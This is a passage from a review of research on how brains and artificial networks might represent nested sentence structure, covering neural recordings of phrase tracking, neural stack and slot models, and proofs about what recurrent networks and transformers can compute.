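Ding and colleagues (2016) looked for phrases in the timing of brain activity instead of its location. They played people a continuous stream of four syllables per second. Every two syllables formed a phrase and every two phrases a sentence, so there were two phrases and one sentence per second. The speech was synthetic and had no pauses or natural intonation to mark these units. According to *Overt and implicit prosody contribute to neurophysiological responses*, MEG showed a rhythm at the syllable rate even in English speakers listening to Mandarin. When people heard their own language, MEG also showed rhythms at the phrase and sentence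 rates.

Ding and colleagues interpreted the slower rhythms as evidence that the brain builds phrases and sentences. *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension* (Frank and Yang, 2018) reproduced these rhythms with a simple computer model that represents individual words but never combines them. Suppose every sentence consists of an adjective, a noun, a verb and another noun. An adjective and a verb then each recur every second, and a noun recurs every half second. A brain that responds differently to nouns and verbs would show both slow rhythms even if it never combined words.

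Another explanation is that listeners may silently supply the intonation that the synthetic speech lacks. The word-level and structural explanations can also both be partly right, and *Structural and sequential regularities modulate phrase-rate neural tracking* argues that structure and word sequence each affect the rhythm at the phrase rate. *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure* raises the possibility that, even if structure contributes, the rhythm is a by-product of phrases that the brain builds by some other process.

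In *Intracranial mapping of linguistic structure building during listening speech comprehension*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same method with electrodes inside the brains of 20 Mandarin-speaking patients. While the patients listened to sentences, about 31% of the 1,743 recording sites followed the syllables, 10% the phrases and 7% the sentences. The auditory cortex responded most strongly to syllables, while superior temporal and inferior frontal areas helped track phrases and sentences. When the researchers shuffled the syllables, fewer than 1% of sites showed the slower phrase or sentence rhythms.

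These recordings locate the rhythms much more precisely than MEG can, but they don't resolve Frank and Yang's objection. Every sentence consisted of a noun phrase and then a verb phrase, so similar words still recurred at regular intervals. Shuffling the syllables removed both the sentence structure and this regularity.

### Activity that rises and falls with open phrases

In *Neurophysiological dynamics of phrase-structure building during sentence processing*, Nelson, El Karoui and colleagues (2017) tracked brain activity word by word, using 721 electrodes in the left hemispheres of 12 patients. The patients read English or French sentences of three to ten words, such as "Bill Gates slept in Paris". About two seconds later they saw a short phrase, such as "he did" or "they should", and decided whether it matched the sentence.

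For each word, the researchers counted the "open nodes", which are the words or completed phrases that still have to join something else. They also counted how many joins the word makes possible. One of their sentences gives these counts:

| | Ten | sad | students | of | Bill | Gates | should | often | sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open nodes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
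| Joins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

At "Gates", six words have not yet been joined. Five joins combine them into one noun phrase, and the next word, "should", adds another open node, so the number of open nodes is 6 − 5 + 1 = 2.

High-gamma activity followed these counts at many sites in the superior temporal and inferior frontal cortex. It rose with each word and fell after a phrase was complete. It even fell slightly after "students", where a reader might briefly think the phrase is complete. The same words in random order did not produce such drops. Part of Broca's area also showed a brief burst of activity when words joined, strongest about 300 milliseconds after the word appeared.

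Because Merge treats a phrase the same way as a word, Nelson and colleagues predicted that a completed phrase waiting to join something would add as much activity as a single waiting word. They found that the two effects rose together across electrodes, with a slope of 1.23, where exact equality would give 1. They considered this close enough to support a single merging operation, although the 95% confidence interval (1.11 to 1.35) excludes 1. In several areas, including the inferior frontal gyrus, completed phrases had a reliably larger effect than single words. Still, a six-word phrase adds far less than six times the activity of one word, so the brain seems to compress the words it has combined.

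Nelson and colleagues also tested whether word predictability could explain the data. Models of word-to-word probability did best only near the back of the temporal lobe, while open nodes explained activity better in most other language areas. The best of these models predicted each word from only the previous one, and another used the whole preceding sequence, but only as parts of speech. Current language models predict words far better than either, so they would be a harder test for the phrase-structure explanation.

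The recordings fitted a bottom-up or a left-corner parser better than a top-down one. In part of Broca's area, the bottom-up parser fitted best. This is surprising, because the memory load of a bottom-up parser keeps growing through a right-branching sentence, and people find those sentences easy. The sentences had at most ten words, so they may have been too short for the load to cause trouble. The brain could also keep words active until a phrase is complete even if it doesn't need to.

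Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that syntax and meaning varied together in these sentences. At the end of "Ten sad students of Bill Gates", the reader has completed a noun phrase but also knows who the sentence is about. Nonsense words would help to separate syntax from meaning, as they did in the fMRI experiments.

The activity might also be explained without phrases. In dependency grammar, words link directly to each other, as an adjective does to its noun, without being grouped into phrases. *A dependency look at the reality of constituency* (2017), a comment on the study, discusses this alternative. A count of words not yet linked to their partners would also tend to rise within a phrase and fall at its end. The two counts differ in detail, so recordings can in principle distinguish them. The brain may also use both kinds of structure, and Lopopolo, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021),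 in *Distinguishing Syntactic Operations in the Brain*, used fMRI to investigate whether different regions are sensitive to each.

Other electrode studies show that the brain registers a word's grammatical role as well as the word itself. In *High gamma response tracks different syntactic structures in homophonous phrases*, patients heard pairs of phrases that sound identical, such as the Italian "la porta", which can mean "the door" or "carries it". High-gamma activity differed between noun phrases and verb phrases in both hemispheres. Sound cannot explain this difference, but the phrases also differ in meaning. *Decoding words during sentence production* reports that recordings from the surface of the brain carry information about words' syntactic roles while people speak. A system for nested sentences would need this information to distinguish the subject of one clause from the subject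 of another.

### Combining words or applying a recursive procedure?

All of these experiments involve hierarchy, but much of it has a fixed number of levels. A device with four states, one for each syllable of a sentence, could produce the rhythms that Ding and colleagues found. An even simpler process could explain why area 44 responds differently to phrases and word lists, because joining words once is enough to turn a list into a phrase.

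Pallier and colleagues and Nelson and colleagues both used sentences that contain self-embedding. "Your new associate" and "Bill Gates" are each noun phrases inside a larger noun phrase. But these phrases sit at the right-hand edge, where a simple loop can generate any number of them, and neither team varied the depth of embedding independently of phrase length. A brain that ran Merge would need the compression that Nelson and colleagues observed, because a completed phrase has to be available as a single unit for the next step, but a brain that had learned to compress a few familiar types of phrase would show it too.

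Three of the fMRI experiments used more than one level of center-embedding and gave each item a separate partner, but none shows that the brain treats every level alike. In the syllable experiment, people had practiced the nested sequences before the scan, so they could have learned a separate pattern for each length. The experiment with German relative clauses detected no extra activity in area 44 for a second level. The experiment that found more activity for nested than for crossed sentences combined shorter and longer sentences, so it does not show whether depth made a difference. *Functional brain plasticity during L1 training on complex sentences* used MEG to record people as they trained on center-embedded sentences in their native language, and focused on the moment when the last clauses close. That is the right moment to examine, but researchers would have to compare closings at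 different depths to detect recursion.

One suitable pair of sentences is:

- The cat that the dog that the rat bit chased ran.
- The rat bit the dog that chased the cat that ran.

The two sentences contain the same 11 words and describe the same three events. The center-embedded sentence leaves up to three subjects without their verbs at once, while the other never leaves more than one. If brain activity rose and fell with this number, that would show that the brain keeps track of unfinished clauses, but a bounded mechanism must do this too.

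Researchers could test whether the brain treats each level of embedding alike by recording high-gamma activity as people read sentences with one, two and three levels. They would train a classifier, a program that learns to recognize patterns, on the activity when the embedded clause in a one-level sentence closes. They would then apply it, without further training, to every clause closing in the deeper sentences. The classifier should still work if the brain performs the same operation each time, as a truly recursive mechanism would, and fail if the brain handles each depth differently.

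Researchers could also compare brain activity just before an inner clause begins with activity just after it ends. After "the cat that the dog that the rat bit", "the cat" and "the dog" still need verbs, just as they do after "the cat that the dog". If the brain has finished with the inner clause and returned to the outer one, activity at these two points should be similar.

Such an experiment would need nonsense words to separate syntax from meaning, and statistical controls for each word's predictability. It should analyze only sentences that people understood, since a failure at depth 3 may mean they lost track of a noun and had nothing left to join. The classifier would also have to target the act of joining rather than the stored words, because a recursive mechanism could keep the subjects of different clauses in different groups of neurons. High-gamma activity combines signals from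 many neurons, so similar patterns at two depths might come from different cells near the same electrode. Recordings from single neurons could show whether the same cells respond each time a clause closes.

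## How could neurons carry out recursion?

The same neurons can handle every level of nesting only if the brain keeps the levels separate. In "the cats the dog chases run", the circuit that matches subjects with verbs already holds "cats" when "dog" arrives. It must match "dog" with "chases", then return to "cats" and match it with "run". If the neurons for both nouns simply stayed active, their activity would not show which noun belongs to which verb. "The dog the dog chased ran" is harder, because the neurons for "dog" would have to represent two animals at once.

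If the brain had a separate circuit for each level of embedding, it would not mix up the clauses. However, each circuit would have to learn the grammar separately, and the brain would not be truly recursive. Alternatively, the brain could use one circuit for all levels and store the unfinished clause while the circuit works on the inner one. Theorists disagree about where the unfinished clause would be stored.

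### A stack in one number

*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that a network of about 1,000 simple units can compute anything a Turing machine can. Each unit's output is the sum of its weighted inputs, except that sums below 0 become 0 and sums above 1 become 1. In place of a tape, the network uses two stacks, which together can do the same work, and stores each stack in the activity level of a single unit.

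Call this activity level q. An empty stack has q = 0. The network can do three things with a stack of bits (zeros and ones):

- Push a bit b: q becomes q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- Read the top bit: calculate 4q − 2, then replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.
- Pop the top bit b: q becomes 4q − 2b − 1.

If 1 stands for a plural noun and 0 for a singular one, the stack can supply the verb forms in "the cats the dog chases run".

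| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "cats": push 1 | 0/4 + 3/4 | q = 0.75 |
| "dog": push 0 | 0.75/4 + 1/4 | q = 0.4375 |
| Read the top bit | 4 × 0.4375 − 2 = −0.25 | 0, so "chases" |
| Pop 0 | 4 × 0.4375 − 1 | q = 0.75 |
| Read the top bit | 4 × 0.75 − 2 = 1 | 1, so "run" |
| Pop 1 | 4 × 0.75 − 3 | q = 0 |

When "dog" arrives, the value for "cats" shrinks to a quarter of its size but remains part of q. Popping "dog" restores it exactly. The mechanism is recursive because the same three formulas work at every depth, and with exact arithmetic it has no depth limit.

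The network also needs a way to switch between popping a stack and leaving it alone. Siegelmann and Sontag do this with a control signal c, which is 1 for "pop" and 0 for "leave". If σ stands for the rule that cuts off values below 0 and above 1, the new value of q is:

σ[σ(4q − 2b + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c)]

When c is 0, the first inner term is never above 0, so only q remains. When c is 1, the second term disappears and the first becomes the formula for popping. The switch pushes the unwanted term to zero or below, much as inhibition silences a neuron.

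Noise is a serious problem for this kind of memory. A 1 on top of the stack puts q at 0.75 or above, and a 0 on top puts it below 0.5. With a cutoff halfway between, at 0.625, the network can tolerate an error of up to 0.125. But each pop multiplies any error by four. Suppose noise shifts q by 0.01 just after the last noun of a sentence with three nouns. The error is 0.01 at the first verb, 0.04 at the second and 0.16 at the third, so the network can reliably read only the first two values. At the third verb, a plural noun with a value of 0.75 could come out as 0.59, and the network would treat it as singular.

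Each further level requires four times the precision, and ten levels would require an error below about one part in two million. A brain could reduce the error by averaging over many neurons, but if their noise is independent, cutting the error to a quarter takes 16 times as many neurons and adds only one level. A noise limit also doesn't match the errors people make. If noise were the limit, the outermost noun should be the least reliable, because its value goes through the most pops, but people have particular trouble with the middle verb.

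*Neurobiological Causal Models of Language Processing* (Fitz, Hagoort and Petersson, 2024) suggests that a neuron's membrane potential, the voltage across its outer surface, could work as a stack of this kind. The paper cites evidence that single neurons can multiply, which pushing and popping require. The voltage would also have to last from one word to the next. But according to *Neurobiological models of sentence processing* (Uhlmann, 2020), the membrane potential integrates input over only tens of milliseconds, while a reader spends several hundred milliseconds on each word. It is therefore poorly suited to storing an unfinished clause, unless some slower process keeps refreshing it.

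### Slots for words and roles

Storing each noun in different neurons avoids the need for such precision. In 2006, Frank van der Velde and Marc de Kamps proposed a "neural blackboard", a set of reusable slots that can form temporary links with words and with each other. A simplified version would handle "the cats the dog chases run" as follows:

1. The neurons for "cats" form a link with a free noun slot, N1.
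2. The neurons for "dog" form a link with another noun slot, N2.
3. "Chases" takes a verb slot, V1, which forms links with N2 as its subject and N1 as its object.
4. "Run" takes a second verb slot, V2, which forms a link with N1 as its subject.

Each link is a small circuit that opens a gate between two groups of neurons and keeps it open by staying active. To find out who ran, the brain activates V2, and activity spreads through the open gates to N1 and then to "cats". If a noun occurs twice, each occurrence has its own slot, so the two dogs remain separate.

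The number of slots and the time the gates stay open both limit the depth of embedding. Until the slots run out, the blackboard can handle every level in the same way, because every noun slot has the same connections. But it needs a control circuit to choose the right slot for each verb. In a center-embedded sentence, this is the slot of the most recent noun without a verb, so the circuit has to keep track of the order of the nouns.

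Recordings from monkeys cast some doubt on gates that depend on continuous activity. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, recorded many neurons at once in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, during a memory task. The neurons alternated between "On" states, when their firing carried information about the remembered item, and "Off" states, when firing returned to its background level. A gate of the kind van der Velde and de Kamps proposed would close during an Off state, unless changes in the synapses or in the neurons themselves preserved the link.

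Fitz and colleagues also question whether the brain needs to build an explicit structure of linked words. They compare comprehension to a program that evaluates an arithmetic expression and returns a number without keeping a diagram of the brackets. But a program that works out 2 × (3 + 4) from left to right must store the 2 while it adds 3 and 4. Fitz and colleagues accept that the brain must also hold partial results in memory, so their account still has to explain how neurons store them.

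Paul Smolensky's tensor products (1990) store words and their roles without giving each word its own slot. One list of numbers represents each word, and another represents each role, such as "subject of the outer clause". To combine a word with a role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, which produces a grid. It then adds up the grids for all the words.

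For example, let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dog" be (3, 1), and let the outer subject be (1, 0) and the inner subject (0, 1). The grids and their sum are:

```
cats × outer     dog × inner      sum
   1  0             0  3          1  3
   2  0             0  1          2  1
```

To find the inner subject, the network multiplies the entries in each row of the sum by (0, 1) and adds the products within that row. The first row gives 1 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3 and the second gives 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the result is (3, 1), the list for "dog".

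In this example each column works like a slot, but roles can also be lists without zeros, so that every unit helps to store every word. For deeper nesting, the network multiplies roles to form new ones, such as "subject of the clause inside the subject's clause". With 100 numbers per word and three roles at each level, the grid needs 300 units for one level, 900 for two and 2,700 for three. If the brain has too few neurons for this, it has to use overlapping roles, which make the words harder to tell apart.

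Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys respond to combinations, such as a particular picture at a particular position in a sequence. A tensor product requires such neurons, but a brain that had learned only a few useful combinations would need them too. They are therefore weak evidence that the brain has a general method of combining any word with any role.

### Going back to the start of the sentence

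*Center-Embedding and Constituency in the Brain* (Mitropolsky, Ejaz and colleagues, 2022) describes a parser built from simulated neurons. The parser recreates the outer clause's state by going through the beginning of the sentence again, instead of saving a copy of that state.

The simulation has several brain areas with random connections. At each step, only a fixed number of neurons in each area fire, those with the strongest input. A connection becomes stronger when its receiving neuron fires just after its sending neuron. With repetition, this produces assemblies, groups of densely connected neurons that fire together. One area contains an assembly for every word, and others hold subjects, verbs and objects. When a word arrives, its assembly fires repeatedly until it has created a linked assembly in the right area. Each word also opens and closes pathways between areas. A noun at the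 start of a sentence, for instance, prepares the parser for a verb.

An area can hold many assemblies, so the subjects of two clauses can coexist there. However, there is only one set of pathways, and the inner clause changes it. Mitropolsky and colleagues considered saving the settings on a stack but saw no biologically plausible way for neurons to do this. Their parser handles "dogs, when they run, chase cats" as follows:

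1. It processes "dogs" and links it to an area for dependent clauses.
2. At the first comma, it resets the pathways. It then parses "when they run" and connects "run" to the link from "dogs".
3. At the second comma, it resets the pathways again and returns to the start of the sentence, which it has kept in working memory. It briefly reactivates "dogs", which restores the pathways to their settings before the interruption.
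4. It skips the inner clause and continues with "chase cats".

The second pass is fast because the assemblies already exist. Each word needs only one round of firing, compared with 20 the first time. A round takes about 20 milliseconds, so each word takes about 20 milliseconds instead of 400. The parser repeats the same steps for a clause inside the inner clause.

The parser produced the right structure for all 20 test sentences, which had depths of 0 to 2. The researchers simplified the task by assuming that the parser can always detect where a clause begins and ends, and that there is only one clause at each depth. But some sentences, such as "The cat the dog chased ran", have no commas or "that" to mark the boundaries. A repeated noun could also cause trouble. When "dog" appears a second time, its assembly would presumably reactivate the partner it created the first time instead of creating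 a new one.

To work out how powerful this method is, Mitropolsky and colleagues defined a "fallback automaton", a finite-state machine that can mark the symbol it is reading and later jump back to the most recent mark, which it then erases. They proved that such machines recognize exactly the context-free languages. To check brackets, for example, the machine marks every opening bracket and jumps back at every closing one. In ([]), the first jump leads from ] to [ and the second from ) to (, so both pairs match. In ([)], the first jump leads from ) to [. These don't match, so the machine rejects the string.

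The machine always returns to the newest mark first, so the marks form a stack. The parser still uses last-in, first-out order, but stores this order in its memory for the words of the sentence. Its depth limit depends on how much of the sentence that memory can keep in the right order, with the interruptions marked. This is demanding, given how easily readers seem to lose words such as "that".

Mitropolsky and colleagues cite experimental evidence for assemblies, but not for the second pass through the outer clause. Researchers could look for this pass in recordings from inside the skull. If the second pass occurs, activity specific to the outer clause's words should briefly return in its original order at the end of an inner clause, and the replay should take longer when there are more of those words.

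### Memory in the neurons themselves

Many neurons fire rapidly when a steady input begins and then slow down, an effect called spike-rate adaptation. *Neuronal spike-rate adaptation supports working memory in language processing* (2020) proposes that these changes store information about earlier words. A neuron that has just fired a lot is less excitable for a while, so its response to the next word depends on what came before.

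Uhlmann demonstrated this with a single simulated neuron. After a strong input and 100 milliseconds of silence, a test input made the neuron fire only once. Without the earlier input, the same test input produced a much stronger response. The neuron had therefore retained information about the earlier input without firing.

Uhlmann also tested networks of such neurons on sentences. A program learned to identify each word's role, such as who did something and to whom, from the network's activity. It trained on about 2,200 sentences and was scored on about 550 others. Scores were higher when the neurons adapted. Networks without feedback loops also did better than networks with them, so circulating activity cannot have been the main source of memory in this model.

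With this kind of memory, the word "cats" in "the cats the dog chases run" leaves some neurons less excitable, which changes how the network responds to every word that follows. The network has no separate step for saving or restoring a clause. A repeated noun is less of a problem than it is for the assembly parser. Fitz and colleagues report that two occurrences of the same word leave such a network in different states, because each follows different words.

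Time, rather than depth, limits this memory. If a word's effect fades exponentially with a time constant T, the fraction left after t milliseconds is e^(−t/T). An inner clause of three words takes about a second to read. With a time constant of 200 milliseconds, less than 1% of the outer subject's effect would remain at the end of the clause. With a time constant of one second, 37% would remain. Longer adaptation does not simply solve the problem, because in the 2020 paper, traces of different words then interfered with each other.

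Fading traces could help explain why distance makes a verb slower to read, but not why people cope better with one long inner clause than with two short ones, one inside the other. A network that uses these traces may also have to learn separately what each mixture of them means. If so, a network that had learned to return from one inner clause would not automatically be able to return from two.

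Of the mechanisms in these models, adaptation has the most direct support from real neurons. *Spike frequency adaptation supports network computations on temporally dispersed information* (Salaj, Subramoney and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a well-known property of a substantial fraction of neurons in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, especially in its higher areas in humans. In the paper's simulations, adaptation had a surprisingly large effect on how well networks used information from the preceding seconds. One example task was reversing a sequence of symbols, which the verbs in a center-embedded sentence also require. But adaptation occurs throughout much of the cortex, so its presence does not show that the brain uses it to store clauses.

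### Rhythms inside rhythms

The brain could also use timing to keep clauses apart. Neural activity has rhythms of different speeds, and a fast rhythm is often strongest at a particular point in the cycle of a slower one. If the slow rhythm has 5 cycles per second and the fast one has 40, each slow cycle contains eight fast ones, and each fast cycle could reactivate a different word. "Cats" might be active in the first and "dog" in the second, so the two nouns would never be active at the same time.

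*ROSE* (Murphy, 2024) bases a theory of syntax on these rhythms. The name stands for representation, operation, structure and encoding. In this theory, single neurons and small groups represent the features of words, and fast activity carries out basic operations on them. Slower rhythms, and the coupling between slow and fast ones, build recursive structures. Further coupling between brain areas then encodes the results for use elsewhere.

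In the example with eight fast cycles, the brain could keep at most eight items apart, or fewer if neighboring cycles blur, because the ratio of the two speeds sets the limit. If each level of nesting had its own rhythm instead, the limit would be the number of rhythms the brain can keep distinct. *The brain dynamics of linguistic computation* (2015) suggests that changes in the coupling of rhythms took the brain from combining items once, as in birdsong, to combining them without limit. Coupling explains how the brain could keep a few items separate, but not how it could keep an unlimited number separate. The brain could free some cycles by compressing each completed phrase into a single item, but this would not help with center-embedding, where the outer clauses are still incomplete.

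*Phase of firing does not reflect temporal order in sequence memory* (2025) tested whether neurons use timing to store order. It used recordings from 1,420 units, each a single neuron or a few neighboring ones, in 16 patients with epilepsy. The patients saw four pictures in a row and had to recognize the sequence about two and a half seconds later. The neurons' firing times within the slow rhythm did not reflect the order of the pictures. The electrodes were in and around the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and not in the main language areas, so the finding counts more against timing as a general code for order than against ROSE itself.

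### Is a noisy brain just a finite-state machine?

Petersson (2005) argues in *On the relevance of the neurobiological analogue of the finite-state architecture* that any real brain is in effect a finite-state machine. Limited memory is one reason, but noise would lead to the same conclusion even if the brain computed with continuous quantities such as voltages. These quantities stay within a limited range, and noise makes nearby values impossible to tell apart, so the range contains only a finite number of distinguishable states. If an activity level lies between 0 and 1 and noise can shift it by 0.01 in either direction, it has only about 50 distinguishable values.

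In *Implicit Artificial Syntax Processing* (2011), Folia, Forkstam and colleagues, including Petersson and Peter Hagoort, conclude that the Chomsky hierarchy is of limited use for understanding the brain, because no brain has unlimited memory of any kind. They think it is more useful to study how neurons represent information, what kind of memory they provide and how noise affects them. They accept that the brain might use a stack of limited depth. In *The neurobiology of syntax* (2012), Petersson and Hagoort also outline a network of spiking neurons for recursive processing, so they are arguing only against unlimited recursion in the brain.

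Folia and colleagues add that recursive processing is a latent capacity of almost any nervous system, because feedback connections are common in the brain. This is true if recursion means only that a network's output becomes part of its next input, but such feedback is not enough for nesting.

Chomsky had already replied to the finite-state argument in 1963. He agreed that a speaker's performance must be that of a finite automaton, but argued that any interesting finite device "will incorporate" the unlimited grammar "as a fundamental component". Folia and colleagues illustrate this with a Turing machine that has a finite tape. The rules in its control unit would work at any depth, and only the length of the tape limits them. They compare the unlimited grammar to frictionless mechanics, which is useful but does not correctly describe the underlying reality.

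The comparison with friction does not refute Chomsky's reply. Friction slows a real pendulum, but gravity acts on it just as it would without friction, so a correct description includes both. A correct description of a noisy numerical stack likewise includes both the noise and the formulas for pushing and popping. Petersson also points out that every machine in the Chomsky hierarchy has a finite control unit and that the machines differ in memory. Calling the brain a finite-state machine therefore means that its memory is limited, but doesn't specify how its control works.

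The control determines whether a machine benefits from better memory. Cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit of the numerical stack from two levels to four, with the same formulas. A machine that only has a separate state for each combination of two nouns would gain nothing from less noise, because it has no state for a third.

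## How much nesting can artificial networks represent and learn?

Researchers can inspect every unit and connection of an artificial network, which they cannot do with a brain. They can therefore use mathematical proofs to determine whether any connection settings would let a network of a given size handle nesting, and separately run experiments to test whether training finds such settings. Much of this work uses bracket languages, usually with two or more types of bracket.

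### The size of a recurrent network

A recurrent network has to keep every unclosed bracket in its hidden state. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) calculated how many units this takes for strings with k types of bracket and at most m brackets open at once. Since m includes the outermost bracket, m = 3 corresponds to a sentence of depth 2, in which three subjects come before the first verb.

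A simple but wasteful method gives every possible combination of open brackets its own unit. Hewitt and colleagues instead build a stack of m slots inside the hidden state. Each slot stores one of k bracket types as a binary code of about log₂ k bits, so the whole stack needs on the order of m log k units. A simple recurrent network uses exactly 6m⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2m units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, keeps and passes on, needs half as many.

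| Bracket types (k) | Most open at once (m) | Possible combinations | Units, simple network | Units, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 63 | 20 | 10 |
| 8 | 3 | 585 | 48 | 24 |
| 8 | 5 | 37,449 | 80 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 3 | about 10¹⁵ | 300 | 150 |

The last row treats every word in a large vocabulary as its own type of bracket, and 150 units are still enough.

The simple network applies the same connections at every step, but an opening bracket should shift the stored items down by one slot and a closing bracket should shift them up. The network therefore computes both versions of the stack at every step, and the incoming bracket sends a strong negative signal that silences the wrong one. Every unit is either fully on or fully off, so small errors disappear at each step, whereas each pop in Siegelmann and Sontag's single-number stack multiplies them by four.

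No other recurrent design could work with far fewer units. As in Chomsky's proof, the memory needs a separate state for each of the k^m possible sequences of open brackets. If it has d units with p bits each, d must be at least (m log₂ k)/p. The proofs assume that p stays fixed however deep the nesting goes, and that units can reach exactly 0 and 1. They also count a network as successful if it gives every permitted next symbol more than some minimum probability and every other symbol less than that minimum.

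The stack works the same way at every level until its slots are full. With two types of bracket, each additional level adds four units to the simple network, connected in the same pattern as the rest. A truly recursive mechanism therefore fits easily into a small network, and it needs far fewer units than one with a separate unit for each combination of brackets.

### Attention instead of a stack

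A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every earlier word, so it does not need to copy open brackets into a stack. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, proved that two layers are enough to generate bracket strings up to any chosen limit D on the number of open brackets:

1. At each position, the first layer subtracts the closing brackets so far from the opening ones. This gives the number still open.
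2. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at which this number was the same. That is the bracket to close next.

In the string ( [ ], the number of open brackets goes 1, 2, 1. After the third symbol, the network finds the latest opening bracket with a count of 1. That bracket is round, so a closing bracket at this point must also be round. The same two steps work at every depth. The limit D matters because the network stores each count as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, and a higher limit puts the angles closer together.

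Yao and colleagues also describe a network that recognizes correct strings with D + 1 layers. Each layer matches the innermost remaining pairs and removes them from consideration, so ([]()) becomes () after one layer and nothing after two. The number of layers therefore limits the depth of nesting the network can handle. The network uses "hard" attention, in which each attention head (a unit that performs one comparison with the other positions) takes information from a single position. Real transformers use "soft" attention, which averages over many positions with different weights.

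Both designs need numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the string's length n, because otherwise the network could not distinguish all the positions. They also represent position i by the fraction i/n, which is unusual.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that a network with hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads cannot judge whether brackets are correctly nested if there is no limit on depth. The proof fixes a small share of the symbols in a long string so that they attract nearly all the attention. The network's answer then depends on a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. For example, if the first fifth of the string consists of opening brackets and the last fifth of closing ones, the middle can still make the string correct or incorrect, but almost none of it affects the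 network's answer.

The same kind of network can recognize aⁿbⁿ, again without pairing particular a's and b's. It finds the length of the string, then checks for any b in the first half or any a in the second half.

Hahn's result for soft attention is weaker. If the network's operations are smooth, changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the final output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. In a long enough string, the network cannot give very different probabilities to a round and a square closing bracket, even when a single earlier symbol determines which is correct. It might still give the correct one a slightly higher probability. Yao and colleagues point out that layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a transformer, can amplify such small differences. Both of Hahn's results concern strings that grow without limit, so little follows from them about sentences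 with three levels of nesting.

### Transformers as shallow circuits

Later proofs compare transformers with circuits. In a threshold circuit, each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough and 0 otherwise. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when, as the input gets longer, the number of layers stays fixed and the number of units grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

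*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming its numerical precision grows logarithmically with input length. This limit arises because the transformer processes all positions at once in few successive steps, which is also its main practical advantage. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the result to levels of precision far beyond practical use, so more precise numbers would not help much. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers that answer without written intermediate steps place them within TC⁰.

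The circuit limit does not rule out recognizing brackets nested to any depth. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that a fixed-depth transformer can recognize correctly nested strings with any number of bracket types. Hahn's first result does not apply because the proof does not restrict each attention head to a single position.

Fixed-depth transformers probably cannot recognize some other context-free languages. One consists of the true-or-false formulas that are true, such as ((T or F) and (T or T)) and (F or T). The value of each outer bracket depends on the values inside it, so the network has to evaluate the brackets as well as match them. Jerad and colleagues say that a fixed-depth transformer cannot recognize this language if TC⁰ is smaller than a related class called NC¹. Most specialists believe that it is smaller, but nobody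 has proved it. The example is relevant to human language because Fitz and colleagues compared understanding a sentence to evaluating an expression. If they are right, matching each verb with its subject is the easier part of understanding a sentence.

The limit may not matter for sentences of ordinary length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that d layers are enough to recognize any finite-state language up to a length that grows exponentially with d, so adding a few layers greatly increases the length a network can handle.

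Jerad and colleagues consider a transformer that repeats some of its layers, applying them each time to their own output. For an input of length N, about log N repetitions are enough to recognize any context-free language, if the network also has on the order of N⁶ blank positions where it can store different ways of dividing the string into phrases. Ignoring constant factors, that is 64 million blanks for a 20-word sentence. If every string has only one possible structure, N³ blanks are enough, or 8,000 for the same sentence, but the network then needs more repetitions. English sentences often have several possible structures, so the method with fewer blanks would not cover all of English.

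### What written steps add

A transformer can also perform more successive steps by generating text. Each word it produces becomes part of its input, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer and pass through the whole network again. This text serves as a memory that the network updates, much like a recurrent network's hidden state.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured how much this adds. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that transformers can solve by writing t(n) intermediate symbols after an input of length n. Their theorem compares this set with what a Turing machine can do in a given number of steps (TIME) or with a given amount of tape (SPACE):

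TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The theorem has these consequences:

| Symbols written | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems a Turing machine solves with about log n cells of tape |
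| About n | All finite-state languages and some others |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a Turing machine solves in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

A Turing machine can check a string of n brackets, nested to any depth, in about n steps by using a tape as a stack. A transformer can therefore do the same by writing about n symbols, each recording one step of the machine.

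The guarantee that n written symbols can replace n machine steps depends on three idealized features. Attention must spread evenly over the positions it selects, a position must not attend to itself, and the network must be able to normalize part of its internal list of numbers separately from the rest. The upper limits hold without these features. All the results assume numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the total length.

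A transformer that succeeds by writing out steps, like a person using paper, may not use the same procedure when it reads a sentence and predicts the next word directly.

### Longer strings and deeper nesting

None of these proofs shows that training will find the right settings. To find out whether it does, researchers train networks on short or shallow strings and then test them on longer or deeper ones. Deeper strings are the more informative test, because a network that had learned a separate method for each familiar level of nesting could still handle any number of extra words between two brackets.

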